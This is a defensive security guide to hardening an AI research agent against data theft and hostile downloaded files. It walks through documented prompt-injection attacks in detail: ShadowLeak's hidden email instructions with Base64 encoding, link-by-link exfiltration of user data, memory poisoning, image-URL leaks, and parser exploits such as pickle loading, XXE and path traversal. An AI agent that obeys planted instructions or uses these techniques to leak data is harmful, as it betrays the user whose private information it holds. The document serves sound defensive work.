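In June 2025, the security firm Radware reported to OpenAI that a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research send personal data to an outside server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a set-up in which the user had connected the agent to a Gmail account and let it browse the web.

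The attacker first sent the user an email that looked like a routine message about a staff restructuring. It also contained instructions for an AI assistant to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and submit them to a "compliance" system, whose web address belonged to the attacker. The attacker could hide these instructions from the user with tiny or white text. Nothing happened until the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email along with the genuine ones, added the employee's details to the attacker's web address and opened it. It didn't ask the user to confirm, and nothing appeared on the screen.

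Radware's first attempts had failed. The agent refused a plain request to send the data, and it searched for suspicious addresses online instead of opening them. Later versions of the email named the browsing tool and blamed failed requests on the internet connection, so that the agent would retry. This got some requests out, but not always with the data attached. The attack finally worked when the email told the agent to convert the data to Base64 "for security". Base64 rewrites text as a random-looking string that anyone can convert back. According to Radware, the model converted the data before the request reached the software that carries it out, so that software received only a harmless-looking string. A filter that searches outgoing requests for names and street addresses would also miss the data. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests.

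The agent's browser runs in OpenAI's data centres, so the request never crossed the employer's network, and an employer that inspects all traffic there would not have seen it. In earlier attacks of this kind, the user's own browser leaked the data by loading an image, which an employer could observe. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

A customer of a hosted agent depends on the provider to log and restrict requests, while a company that runs its own agent can do both itself. The logs matter because the agent's answer rarely reveals the theft. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports a local test of agents that preview addresses automatically, in which an attacker could cause an unintended request with a probability of about 0.89. Safety checks that examined only the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the data over several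 requests made the theft less reliable, but it can get past a filter that inspects each request separately.

### How often models send the data

ShadowLeak was a single attack refined against one product, whereas Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of theft on 28 models with a fixed set of attacks in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*. Their agent could fetch web pages and search a company's internal knowledge base, which contained a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha". The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret, insert it into a web address and request that address. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the secret appeared in their server log.

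The researchers wrote the hidden instruction in 89 ways and tested each in 12 variants, such as a shortened version or a Hindi translation, for 1,068 attempts per model. xAI's Grok 4 sent the secret in 72.4% of attempts. The next two models did so in 28 to 29%, fifteen of the 28 models stayed below 2%, and six never sent it. Zero successes in 1,068 attempts is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to these attacks.

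Model size didn't predict resistance. Attacks succeeded less often against the larger of two Hermes 4 models than the smaller (0.1% against 6.0%), but more often against the larger of two Qwen3 models (28.3% against 8.2%). Rall and colleagues attribute resistance to training instead, in particular OpenAI's practice of teaching models to rank instructions by their source. Undisguised instructions worked in over 12% of attempts, more than any disguised variant, and models now seem to recognise instructions written in Base64. In ShadowLeak, Base64 concealed the stolen data rather than the instruction, so this result isn't evidence that models would refuse to encode data on request.

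All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agent had no protection beyond the models' own training. But the test was lenient in one respect, because Rall and colleagues tried each variant only once, and a real attacker can retry and rewrite. They found OpenAI's models almost immune to their fixed list, but Radware succeeded against a different OpenAI model after several rounds of rewriting.

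### Rules about which addresses the agent may open

Since the model doesn't refuse reliably, ordinary code should check each address before the fetch tool requests it. The obvious rule is an allowlist of trusted domains. For the electricity agent, the list might contain the domains of the 12 national regulators and a few statistical offices.

OpenAI gives two reasons why such a list is not enough. First, many legitimate sites use redirects, which send the visitor on to another address. If the check covers only the original address, an attacker can route a request through a trusted site to their own server, so the fetch tool has to check every address along the way. Second, strict lists produce so many warnings about harmless sites that users learn to click through them.

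A trusted site can also record data for an attacker without any redirect. Willison has collected several cases. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms. Because a form stores data that arrives inside an address, an attacker's form could collect the contents of a user's emails. Salesforce's list of trusted domains for its Agentforce product included one whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor planted instructions containing an API key from an attacker's account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Each domain was on the list for a sensible reason, but whoever compiled the list had not considered everything a stranger could do there.

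OpenAI now checks the exact address an agent wants to open, instead of the domain, against an index of public web addresses. A crawler with no access to any user's conversations builds the index. If the address is already there, someone published it independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. During a long research run with nobody watching, the agent will presumably have to try another site. The rule would have stopped ShadowLeak, because no crawler could have recorded an address containing that employee's encoded details.

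The check works only where developers apply it. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI introduced an earlier address check in December 2023, but its macOS and iOS apps lacked it. A builder can avoid such gaps by routing every request, including those from scripts, through one program that checks it. Scripts also need their own network rules.

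Anthropic's fetch tool can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, and Claude can't construct new ones, according to documentation that Willison quoted in September 2025. An address could come from a user's message, the developer's own tools, a search result or a page that Claude had already fetched. If a hostile page told Claude to append private data to an address and open it, the tool would block the request because the combined address had not appeared in the conversation. Willison noted that this protection has a weakness because developers' programs often paste untrusted text into the user's message, and a stranger's links then count as the user's own.

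### Sending data by choosing among links

In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around Anthropic's rule that didn't require Claude to construct any addresses. Text on Paul's website told Claude that it had to identify its user to pass a security check, and that it should find the user's profile by going through the site letter by letter. Each page offered links for the possible next letters. Claude followed these links, which the rule allowed because the site had supplied them, and the order of its requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site displayed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, an example of the cloaking described earlier.

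Anthropic has since fixed this. The fetch tool no longer opens links found on fetched pages and accepts only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned.

The attack works because a choice conveys information even if every option is harmless. Information theory measures this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A choice among *N* equally likely links carries log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among 26 links, one for each letter of the alphabet, carries about 4.7 bits. Ten such choices carry about 47 bits and can spell any ten-letter name.

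Many secrets can leak through very little data. If a page offers one link for each of the 12 countries in the comparison, and the planning document has convinced the agent that one country matters most, a single click can reveal which one (3.6 bits). The electricity run opens 120 pages, so an attacker who could steer every request could extract about 120 letters, or some 20 words.

Radware had used the same trick against ChatGPT months earlier. After previous attacks, OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given. In the attack described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a malicious email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them one after another to spell out private data from the inbox. Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*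 (2024) had already described the idea, but ChatGPT then opened at most 10 addresses per prompt, which limited the attack to 10 characters per prompt.

OpenAI's index makes the trick harder because the attacker's pages must already be in it. But Embrace The Red points out that a larger blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could assign meanings to thousands of pages. With 1,000 pages, each request carries about 10 bits and could stand for a whole word.

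Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or answering repeated requests from a stored copy. This makes names with repeated letters awkward to spell but hardly changes the theoretical capacity. Ten different links out of 26, opened in order, still carry 44 bits instead of 47. If the requests also arrive in random order, the attacker learns only which ten links the agent opened, and the capacity falls to 22 bits. ZombieAgent's attackers could already get around both limits by supplying a separate set of addresses for each position in the word. A ten-letter name then takes 260 links, and the agent never has to open the same one twice.

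A cap on the number of pages per site seems more useful, because it directly limits how much data can leak. If the agent can open at most three pages on an unfamiliar site, choosing each from 26 links, the attacker gets about 14 bits per site. The attacker can register more sites, but each one has to get past the same rules.

| Rule for the fetch tool | Address built from private data | Choice among ready-made addresses | What the research loses |
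|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted domains only | Gets out if a trusted site records or forwards it | Gets out through the same sites | Every source not on the list |
| Only addresses in an independent index | Blocked | Gets out if the attacker's pages are in the index | Very new pages and many database queries |
| Addresses from the user, search results or fetched pages | Blocked | Gets out | Addresses that the agent could have worked out itself |
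| Addresses from the user or search results only | Blocked | Gets out only if search returns the attacker's set of links | Links on a page, such as a regulator's link to its tariff file |

Builders can combine these rules, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) recommends also limiting the volume of requests and how random their parameters look. A randomness check might have flagged the encoded string in ShadowLeak, but it would miss a link that ends in a single letter.

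### Queries that reveal private facts without an attack

An agent can leak private facts even when nobody has planted an instruction, simply by researching well, because a precise query contains details. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combine a fictional company's internal documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which the answer to one becomes part of the next. In one example, the internal documents state that the online traffic of a shop called Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020, and the agent then needs that figure to find a public document.

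A second language model acted as the observer and received only the agent's web queries, in order, as a search provider would. In the example, two queries ask about the traffic growth of Lee's Market and a third asks about something else that involves 15%. None of them contains the private fact, but an observer who reads all three can guess it. This is the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information reveal a secret when combined.

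The main results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. A run counts as a leak if the observer got at least one private fact completely or partly right.

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved completely | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |
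| Trained for both, with all names removed from its queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training the model only to do better research made it leak more, partly because it searched more often. Telling the original model to avoid leaks reduced them only to 25.5%, mostly by making it search less. The effect of this instruction varied across the six models Gurung and colleagues tested, from a large drop in leaks to almost no change. Training for privacy changed the wording of the queries. The share naming the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%, although the model sent more queries per task than before.

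Leaving out the company's name probably helps less against a real search provider than it does in this test, because the provider links every paid query to a customer account and may already know which company is asking. The measured leak rate also depends on the observer's skill. It rose from 7.3% to 14.3% for the privacy-trained agent when Gurung and colleagues used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, as the observer on 100 of the tasks. A provider that keeps its logs could run a better model over them years later.

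The test exaggerates the danger in other respects. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to make the agent use private facts in public queries, and the observer saw every query from one task with nothing else mixed in. They trained only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to the same training.

### What a network operator can infer

Encryption hides queries and full addresses from an internet provider or a company's network administrator, but it usually doesn't hide domain names. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such an observer could learn from which domains an agent visits, in what order, when, and how much data is transferred. Research agents are unusually exposed because they visit many sites in a short burst. In the experiments, agents visited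 an average of 65 to 144 different domains per question, depending on the dataset and the agent.

The attacker first runs a research agent on known questions and records the domains each one produces. A language model is given five of these pairs as examples and guesses the question behind a new sequence of domains. The paper reports that this recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" of users' prompts. This figure reflects how similar the guesses were to the real questions, as scored from 0 to 1 by another model, not the share of questions reconstructed. In the best-known set-up, the average score was 0.77 for the type of task and 0.74 for the type of source, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. An observer of the electricity run would therefore probably learn that someone is comparing official data, but would be somewhat less likely to learn exactly what data. However,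 with 12 national regulators among the domains, the subject would be fairly easy to guess.

Jeong and colleagues also invented a set of people, simulated a week of research by each, and recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The questions were written to reflect some of these traits, which probably made the traits easier to recover than those of real users.

The attack assumes that the agent runs on the user's own network, without a VPN or encrypted domain look-ups. Running an agent locally keeps documents away from a cloud company but exposes the pattern of domains it visits to the local internet provider. A VPN hides the domains from that provider but reveals them to the VPN company. The researchers' defences, which add decoy research or steer the agent towards fewer, more general sites, made the attack 29% less effective on average.

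### Images and links in the finished report

A planted instruction can make the model write private data into the address of an image. If the reader's program loads the image automatically, it sends that data to the server in the address, even after the agent has stopped working. In May 2026, Willison described this flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and the emails could contain images from outside servers. An attacker could use the image addresses to obtain download links for the user's files that worked without a password.

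An ordinary link is safer because someone has to click on it, but messaging apps remove that protection when they fetch the linked page to show a preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through Telegram. With the default settings, Telegram requested the attacker's address as soon as the agent's message arrived. OpenClaw has a setting that turns these previews off.

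The program that displays the report should therefore load nothing from outside the report. The agent can include any charts as files within it. The harness can also compare every link in the report with its record of the pages the agent opened, and delete any link that isn't there. This check keeps legitimate citations, because the agent has read their sources, but removes newly constructed addresses that a reader might have clicked on.

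### Separating public research from private documents

The rules so far restrict how data can leave, but the agent still holds data worth stealing. It is more reliable to ensure that no part of the system has private data and web access at the same time. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* recommends this separation even when the model itself is compromised. It studies models with a hidden backdoor, where three kinds of filters on retrieved content failed to stop the theft because the stolen data travelled in requests that looked relevant to the task.

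For the electricity agent, this means running the two phases that OpenAI suggests as two separate agents that share only the notes from the public research. The second agent, which reads the planning document, must have no search tool, no fetch tool and no network access for its scripts.

The separation has to hold in both directions, including across runs. ChatGPT's designers partly separated stored memories from connected services such as Gmail by blocking a chat from using memory once it had used a connected service. Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and a connected service afterwards. A malicious file could write an instruction into memory, and in later chats ChatGPT read the memory, opened the attacker's email and followed the instructions there. If the second electricity agent saves anything that the next public run will read, such as a "lessons learned" file, the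 planning document can leak through it.

If an agent has to finish its web research before it reads private files, private facts can't guide its searches. MosaicLeaks shows the worst case. Of its 1,001 tasks, 790 combine internal and public documents, and the agent can't go back to the web to look up a public question that depends on an internal answer. But Gurung and colleagues had to build these chains themselves. They started from DRBench, a set of 100 business research tasks, and found that the internal and public parts of its tasks could be solved entirely in parallel. DRBench's companies are fictional, so this is only modest evidence that separating web research from private data does little harm to ordinary business research.

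Where the private document does matter, the public agent can collect more than necessary. Suppose the plan concerns customers with heat pumps in Portugal. Searching only for Portuguese heat-pump tariffs would reveal the country, so the public agent collects heat-pump tariffs for all 12 countries and the second agent uses only the Portuguese ones. If each country takes five extra pages, the company pays for 60 extra pages instead of five.

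Another option is to let the second agent propose follow-up questions for a new public run. A person can review a short list of questions far more easily than 120 page requests, although planted text in the public notes may have influenced the list. The agent could hide private data in the wording of its questions, so it is safer to have it choose from a fixed menu. A menu of 12 countries and 10 topics allows 120 possible questions, so each question can reveal at most 6.9 bits. Three questions could still disclose that the company is interested in Portugal and heat pumps, but they could not contain the text of the plan.

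## Storing and opening downloaded files

The electricity agent downloads 30 files from regulators, suppliers and statistical offices. The main danger at this stage is a file crafted to exploit a flaw in the program that unpacks or reads it. Apache Tika, an open-source program that extracts text from many types of document, has had dozens of such flaws in its own code or its components. Tika's *Security Model* advises users, "Assume a hostile file may crash, hang, or take over the parsing process".

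A staging procedure keeps many maliciously crafted files away from the parser and limits what the rest can do. The table shows a procedure for the electricity run, on a machine with 20 GB of free disk space. The size and count limits for archives come from Docling, a converter that prepares documents for language models. Docling added them in version 2.91.0 to fix a flaw, according to OSV's *GHSA-r3xg-rg9j-67fv* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The other numbers are examples.

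| Step | Rule in the electricity run |
|---|---|
| Limit size and count | At most 50 MB per file and 40 files |
| Assign a new filename | A random name that contains no part of the original |
| Record source and hash | One entry per file, kept outside the staging area |
| Check the real type | Only PDF, XLSX, CSV and ZIP, judged by content |
| Store without execute permission | The parser can read the file, but nothing can start it as a program |
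| Unpack archives under limits | 300 MB in total, 10 MB per file, 1,000 files, two levels deep, no links |
| Parse in a separate process | 60 seconds, 1 GB of memory, no network access, no keys |
| Pass on the result | Only plain text or a simple table; the original stays in the staging area |

### Archives that expand

A server may not report a file's size before sending it, or may report the wrong size, so the downloader has to count the bytes as they arrive and stop at the limit. Forty files of 50 MB take up 2 GB, which fits easily on the disk.

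Archives need a second limit because they grow when a program unpacks them. The usual compression method in ZIP files can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of up to about 1,032, so a crafted 50 MB archive can expand to about 52 GB, which is more than the 20 GB disk can hold. With the 300 MB limit on unpacked data, the unpacker stops after reading about 0.3 MB of that archive. Even if all 40 files were archives that reached both limits, they would take up 2 GB + 40 × 0.3 GB = 14 GB.

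The limit on total size provides most of the protection, because without it 1,000 files of 10 MB each would come to 10 GB per archive. If a regulator's archive contains a genuine 15 MB price table, the builder can raise the per-file limit without much risk.

The timing of a limit check also matters. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling package* includes a case in which Docling listed all the files in an archive before comparing their number with the maximum, so a small archive with a huge number of empty files could still exhaust the memory. An unpacker should likewise count the bytes it actually writes and ignore the sizes stated in the archive, which the attacker can choose.

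An archive can also contain other archives. In 2019, Tika's developers fixed a crash caused by a crafted archive that produced a copy of itself each time Tika unpacked it, according to stack.watch's *Tika Apache Tika*. A limit on nesting depth prevents this. The electricity run needs two levels to open an XLSX spreadsheet inside a ZIP file, because the spreadsheet is itself a ZIP archive.

An XML file can expand when it is parsed, even if it isn't in an archive, because XML lets an author define abbreviations that refer to other abbreviations. If each one stands for ten copies of the one before, nine levels produce a billion copies from a file of a few hundred bytes. A memory limit on the parser can catch this, but a file size limit can't. Disk space needs separate attention because Apache Tika's built-in isolation limits memory and time but not the temporary files its components write. The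 Tika project recommends putting the temporary folder on a volume that can fill up without harming the machine.

### Filenames and links that lead outside the folder

In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above". If a program saves a file under a name supplied by a stranger, dots in that name can place the file outside the intended folder and overwrite something elsewhere. This is called path traversal.

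Unstructured, a library that splits documents into text for language models, had a path traversal flaw in its handling of email attachments. The library saved attachments from Outlook's MSG files under the names given in the email, so an attacker could overwrite a scheduled task or part of a Python package, and the machine would later run the attacker's version. Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* reproduces the developers' advisory on the flaw, which is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-64712. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the flaw only affects programs that switch on attachment processing. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation on the day of publication, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

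Checking where a path leads before writing to it is an obvious defence, but programmers often get this check wrong. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-41245* (2026) describes how junrar, a library that unpacks RAR archives, only tested whether the destination began with the same characters as the permitted folder. If that folder was /tmp/extract, a file could still end up in /tmp/extract_evil. Ordinary downloads carry the same risk because a server can suggest a filename. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44023* reports that Docling's core library could turn such a suggestion into an unsafe local path until version 2.74.1.

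Saving downloads under random filenames removes the need to check the original names, because no text written by a stranger becomes part of a path. Every file extracted from an archive or an email should also get a random name. The original name can be kept in the record as plain data, since it may be useful. For example, the agent can infer from "tariffs_2026_provisional.xlsx" that the prices may change.

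Archives can also contain links, entries that point to another place on the disk. Suppose the first entry in an archive is a link called "data" that points to a system folder, and the second is a file called "data/prices.csv". The second name looks harmless, but an unpacker that follows the link writes the file into the system folder. A link can also expose data. If "prices.csv" is a link to a file of keys, the parser will read the keys and pass them to the model as a price table. Tariff archives don't need links, so the unpacker should discard any links it finds.

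### Files of the wrong type

A file's name is weak evidence of its type. Most mismatches are accidental, as when a regulator has moved a PDF and the downloader saves the server's error page under the PDF's name. Most file types begin with characteristic bytes, so a small program can check the start of a file against the permitted types. CSV files have no such bytes, so the program can only test whether the content is plain text with a consistent number of columns.

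The type check should run in the sandbox along with the parser, because checking a file's type can itself involve parsing. For example, a program has to look inside a ZIP file to tell whether it is a spreadsheet. Docling's problem with empty files could occur during format detection.

An attacker can also construct a file that is valid as two types at once. Apache Tika does not identify such files, and its developers warn that people can craft files to defeat its type detection. Many converters use their own type detection to choose a parser, so the harness may accept a file as a CSV table while the converter sends it to the parser for some obscure format. A builder should therefore switch off every format that the run doesn't need in both the converter and the harness.

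Storing downloaded files without execute permission prevents the operating system from running them directly as programs. It does not protect against flaws in the parsers that read them, and a script can still pass a file to Python or another interpreter, which only needs permission to read it.

### What to record about each file

Before anything opens a file, the harness should record the address the agent requested, the final address after any redirects, the time, the file's original name and size, and a hash. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from the file's content, and changing a single digit in the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash. After parsing, the harness can add the detected file type, the parser's version and the outcome.

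If a regulator later replaces its tariff file, the record and the stored copy show which edition a price came from. Hashing the file again just before parsing and comparing the result with the recorded hash shows whether the file changed in the staging area. Hashes also identify duplicates, so if a supplier's site and a comparison portal offer files with the same hash, the agent has only one source for that price.

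When somebody discovers a flaw in the parser, a company can search its records for every run that opened a PDF with the vulnerable version and check those runs first.

A hash doesn't show that a file is genuine, because a file with false prices also has a valid hash. Some publishers post a hash next to the download link, but an attacker who can replace the file on that site can probably replace the hash too.

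### How opening a PDF can run code

Extracting text from a PDF with pdfminer.six, a popular Python library, could run an attacker's code. Some PDFs with Chinese, Japanese or Korean text name the table that maps their character codes to characters instead of including it, and the library loads that table from its own folder. It used to store these tables as pickles, Python's format for saving objects. Loading a pickle can call Python functions that the file specifies, so a program should never load one from an untrusted source.

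CVE-2025-64512 arose because a PDF could control which pickle the library loaded. According to OSV's *GHSA-wf5f-4jwr-ppcp* (2025), the library added ".pickle.gz" to a name in the PDF and looked for that file in its own folder. But if the name was a full path, the library used that path instead. A crafted PDF could therefore point to an attacker's pickle, and the code inside would run with all the parser's permissions.

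The attacker also has to put the pickle where the parser can reach it. This is easier on Windows, where the path can lead to the attacker's own server. On Linux and macOS, the pickle must already be on the machine, and the attacker must know exactly where. This is difficult in many cases, according to the advisory, but a research agent can make it easy. The agent may download the PDF and the pickle from the same hostile site, and if it keeps the original names in a fixed folder, the attacker can predict the path. Saving downloads under random names without the original ending prevents this, because the library only loads files that end in ".pickle.gz".

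The first fix left the library dependent on pickles. According to GCVE's *GHSA-F83H-GHPP-7WCC* (2025), anyone who could write to a folder where the library looks for its tables could still plant a pickle there. In the demonstration, an ordinary user did this in a shared upload folder and gained full control of the machine, because the parser was running as administrator. The US government's record of this second flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-70559 Detail* (2026), attributes it to an incomplete patch. Debian's *CVE-2025-70559* notes that the developers then replaced the pickles with JSON, which stores only data.

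A builder who can't update immediately should at least keep the staging area off the library's search path and run the parser under an account with few permissions.

### Documents that pull in other files

A crafted document can also cause damage without running code. In XML, an abbreviation called an entity can stand for the content of a file or web address, and a parser with unsafe settings fetches that content and inserts it. Attacks that use this feature are called XML external entity (XXE) injection.

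PDFs can contain forms written in XML, and Tika processed these forms with unsafe settings. The project's advisory, *CVE-2025-54988* (Allison, 2025), warns that a crafted form could let an attacker read sensitive data or send requests to internal systems. If a local file ends up in the text extracted for a research agent, it also enters the model's context, and the agent can then leak its contents in a search query.

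Security researcher Hanno Böck (2025), replying on the same mailing list, blamed the flaw mainly on Java's standard library, since most other XML libraries have adopted safer defaults. But the problem also occurs outside Java. Red Hat (2026) describes an XXE flaw in the US patent parser of Docling, which is written in Python.

Converters made for language models have had many flaws of this kind. GitLab lists 14 advisories in 2026 for one such converter, Docling, and seven of them describe ways a document could read files on the machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44022*, Docling followed LaTeX include commands, which insert one file into another, to any file the process could read and put its contents into the converted text. An image reference in an OpenDocument file could do the same, and Docling's setting for blocking local files didn't apply to that format. Another flaw let web pages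 run JavaScript while Docling rendered them, but only if the user had switched rendering on.

Docling's fourteen advisories don't prove that it is less safe than its competitors, because flaws in code that nobody examines go unreported. Tika had a similar flaw for years, starting with version 1.8, before its developers announced it in July 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-66755* describes how a set of files in a scientific data format could make Tika include other local files in the extracted text.

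All these file-reading flaws are useful to an attacker only if there is something worth reading. An attacker gains very little if the parser's sandbox has only one downloaded file, no keys and no network access.

### Fixed versions and incomplete fixes

| Flaw | Fixed in | Made public | What an attack requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| pdfminer.six, CVE-2025-64512 | 20251107 | 7 November 2025 | A crafted PDF, and a pickle at a path the attacker knows |
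| pdfminer.six, CVE-2025-70559 | 20251230 | 7 November 2025; CVE record on 3 February 2026 | Write access to a folder where the library looks for tables |
| Apache Tika, CVE-2025-66516 | tika-core 3.2.2 | 20 August 2025 under another number; extended on 4 December 2025 | A PDF with a crafted form |
| Unstructured, CVE-2025-64712 | 0.18.18 | 4 February 2026 | A crafted MSG file, with attachment processing switched on |

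The Tika flaw has two CVE numbers because the first notice listed the wrong component. It advised users to upgrade the PDF module, but the error was in the core library. Allison (2025) explained 106 days later, in *CVE-2025-66516*, that anyone who had upgraded only the PDF module was still vulnerable.

Incomplete fixes are common in document-parsing software. Tika's developers added a limit on XML expansion in 2018, but the program dropped the limit after the first document. Users who installed the first pdfminer.six fix the day it came out remained exposed to the second flaw for 53 days. Those who relied on CVE records waited 88 days to learn of it.

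Version numbers can also be misleading, because Linux distributions often add a fix to an old version without changing its main number. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025) lists a repaired package for Ubuntu 24.04 whose version number still begins with 20221105. But Debian's tracker has listed the package in its stable release, trixie, as vulnerable to the second flaw when the development versions already had the fix. A builder should check the distribution's own tracker for each flaw.

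### Parsing in a separate process

If the parser runs inside the harness, one file that causes an endless loop stops the whole research run. Tika's developers treat a crash in this set-up as an ordinary bug, so users may never see a security notice about it. They recommend running the parser in a separate process with time and memory limits, so that the harness can end and restart it.

Some converters add a risk by running as a small server that other programs on the machine can call. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* reports that any local program could use the server version of Microsoft's MarkItDown converter to read files outside its working folder. On a research agent's machine, that program could be a script the model has written. Tika's developers warn that even a web page open in a browser on the same machine may be able to reach Tika's server.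 The browser and the converter should therefore run on separate machines.

The harness should pass on only the extracted text or table, but extraction doesn't remove planted instructions, links that run JavaScript, or cells that a spreadsheet program would treat as formulas. If the electricity agent delivers its results as a spreadsheet, the harness should store prices as numbers and everything else as text, so that nothing from a downloaded file runs when the user opens the spreadsheet.

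### Converting, rendering, scanning or refusing

A builder has several ways to reduce the risk further.

| Option | What it removes | What it misses | What data it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to a simpler format, such as CSV | Macros, scripts and embedded files | Flaws in the converter itself; planted text | Formulas, merged headings, sometimes units |
| Render pages to images | The above, plus links and invisible text | Flaws in the renderer; visible planted text | Exact characters and the structure of tables |
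| Scan for malware | Known malicious files | New or altered attacks; false data | Files that cause a false alarm |
| Refuse a format | All attacks that need that format's parser | Attacks in the permitted formats | Every source in that format |

Converting or rendering a file requires a program to open the original, so this moves the danger to that program rather than eliminating it. Both are worthwhile if the program runs in the sandbox and every later step receives only the converted or rendered output.

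Converting a file can lose information that affects the answer. A spreadsheet cell that displays "€0.24" may contain only the number 0.24, with the currency stored as formatting. Depending on the converter, the CSV file may then omit the currency, which is a serious problem in a comparison across 12 countries. When the data is in an image, the model may misread 0.13 as 0.18.

Rendering is still useful for checking the few prices that decide the ranking. A PDF stores the shapes of its characters separately from the information that programs use to extract text, so it can display one price and produce another when a program extracts its text. Tika doesn't identify files built to exploit this, but the harness can render the pages containing those prices and compare them with the extracted text.

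Malware scanners mostly look for patterns from earlier attacks, and attackers can adapt to these scanners as they can to injection detectors. Before version 0.0.29, Picklescan, a scanner for dangerous pickles, missed a built-in Python function that can run code, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. A scanner also needs a sandbox because it has to read the hostile file. Scanning seems most useful for original files that the agent gives to people, who may open them in Excel with macros enabled.

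Refusing a format is the only option that removes a parser entirely. The electricity run would lose almost nothing by refusing MSG, RAR and LaTeX files, but it needs PDFs because regulators publish so many of their tariffs in them. A run can also refuse only some files of a given format. As a stopgap for the Tika flaw, Acunetix's *Apache Tika XXE via PDF XFA content* suggests rejecting PDFs that contain forms, which would exclude some official documents but probably few price tables.

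A reasonable order is to refuse formats the task doesn't need, convert the rest in the sandbox, and then render only the pages whose figures matter most.

### What a bad file looks like in the logs

Apache Tika's *Security* guide lists three results that the harness may receive when a separate parser process fails: OOM (out of memory), TIMEOUT and UNSPECIFIED_CRASH. Tika's server reports such failures as HTTP error 503. None of these failures proves an attack, because damaged files can also cause them.

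| Log entry | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and content disagree | An error page saved as a PDF | A disguised file | Don't parse; look for the file elsewhere |
| Archive limit exceeded | A large genuine dataset | An archive built to fill the disk | Stop; ask a person if the source matters |
| OOM or TIMEOUT | A very long or damaged document | A file built to exhaust memory or cause an endless loop | Retry once at most, then record and continue |
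| UNSPECIFIED_CRASH | A bug in the parser | A failed attempt to run code | Keep the file for examination |
| Blocked network connection from the parser | A document with remote images | XXE, or code that is already running | Discard the sandbox and all its output |
| Success, but no text | Scanned pages | A file built to confuse the parser | Render the pages |

Retries can use up a run's time. If five of the 30 files hang and the harness tries each one three times with a 60-second limit, it loses 15 minutes, or half the planned run. The final report should list the files that the agent couldn't open. Otherwise a supplier whose price list crashed the parser disappears from the comparison without explanation.

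A successful attack may produce no error, because once the attacker's code is running, it can return ordinary text and write an ordinary log entry. The sandbox's record of network connections and file access is more reliable, provided the parser can't alter it.

Log files may also contain text from the document, including control characters that change what a terminal displays. The Apache Tika project therefore advises against viewing raw logs in a terminal that interprets them. The model shouldn't receive raw logs either, because an error message can include an instruction planted in the document. A fixed status code such as TIMEOUT gives the model enough information to look for another source.

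## Running the scripts that clean and convert the data

After parsing, the electricity agent needs a Python normalisation script to turn the 30 files into one price table. Running the script can be unsafe even if it only renames columns and multiplies numbers, because strangers wrote both the web pages that the model read beforehand and the data that the script processes.

Harm can come from the data, the code or the packages (ready-made libraries) that the code uses. An otherwise harmless script may execute part of the data it reads, a planted instruction may change the code the model writes, and a package may contain malware.

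### Data that runs as code

Suppose one regulator's table gives a price as "0.20+0.046", the net price plus tax. The quickest way to turn this into a number is Python's eval function, which executes text as code and returns the result. But eval would execute any other expression in the cell too, including one that reads a file or starts a program. Tests with harmless files wouldn't reveal the flaw, because eval converts their prices correctly. A safer script splits the text at the plus sign, converts both parts to numbers and rejects anything else.

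Scripts also call other programs through the shell, the system's command line, where some characters have a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts the next. If the script builds a command using a supplier's name from a cell, that name can contain a second command, which the shell will also run. Random filenames in the staging area don't prevent this, because the supplier's name comes from inside the file. Python can instead start the program directly and pass each argument separately, so that a semicolon is treated as ordinary text.

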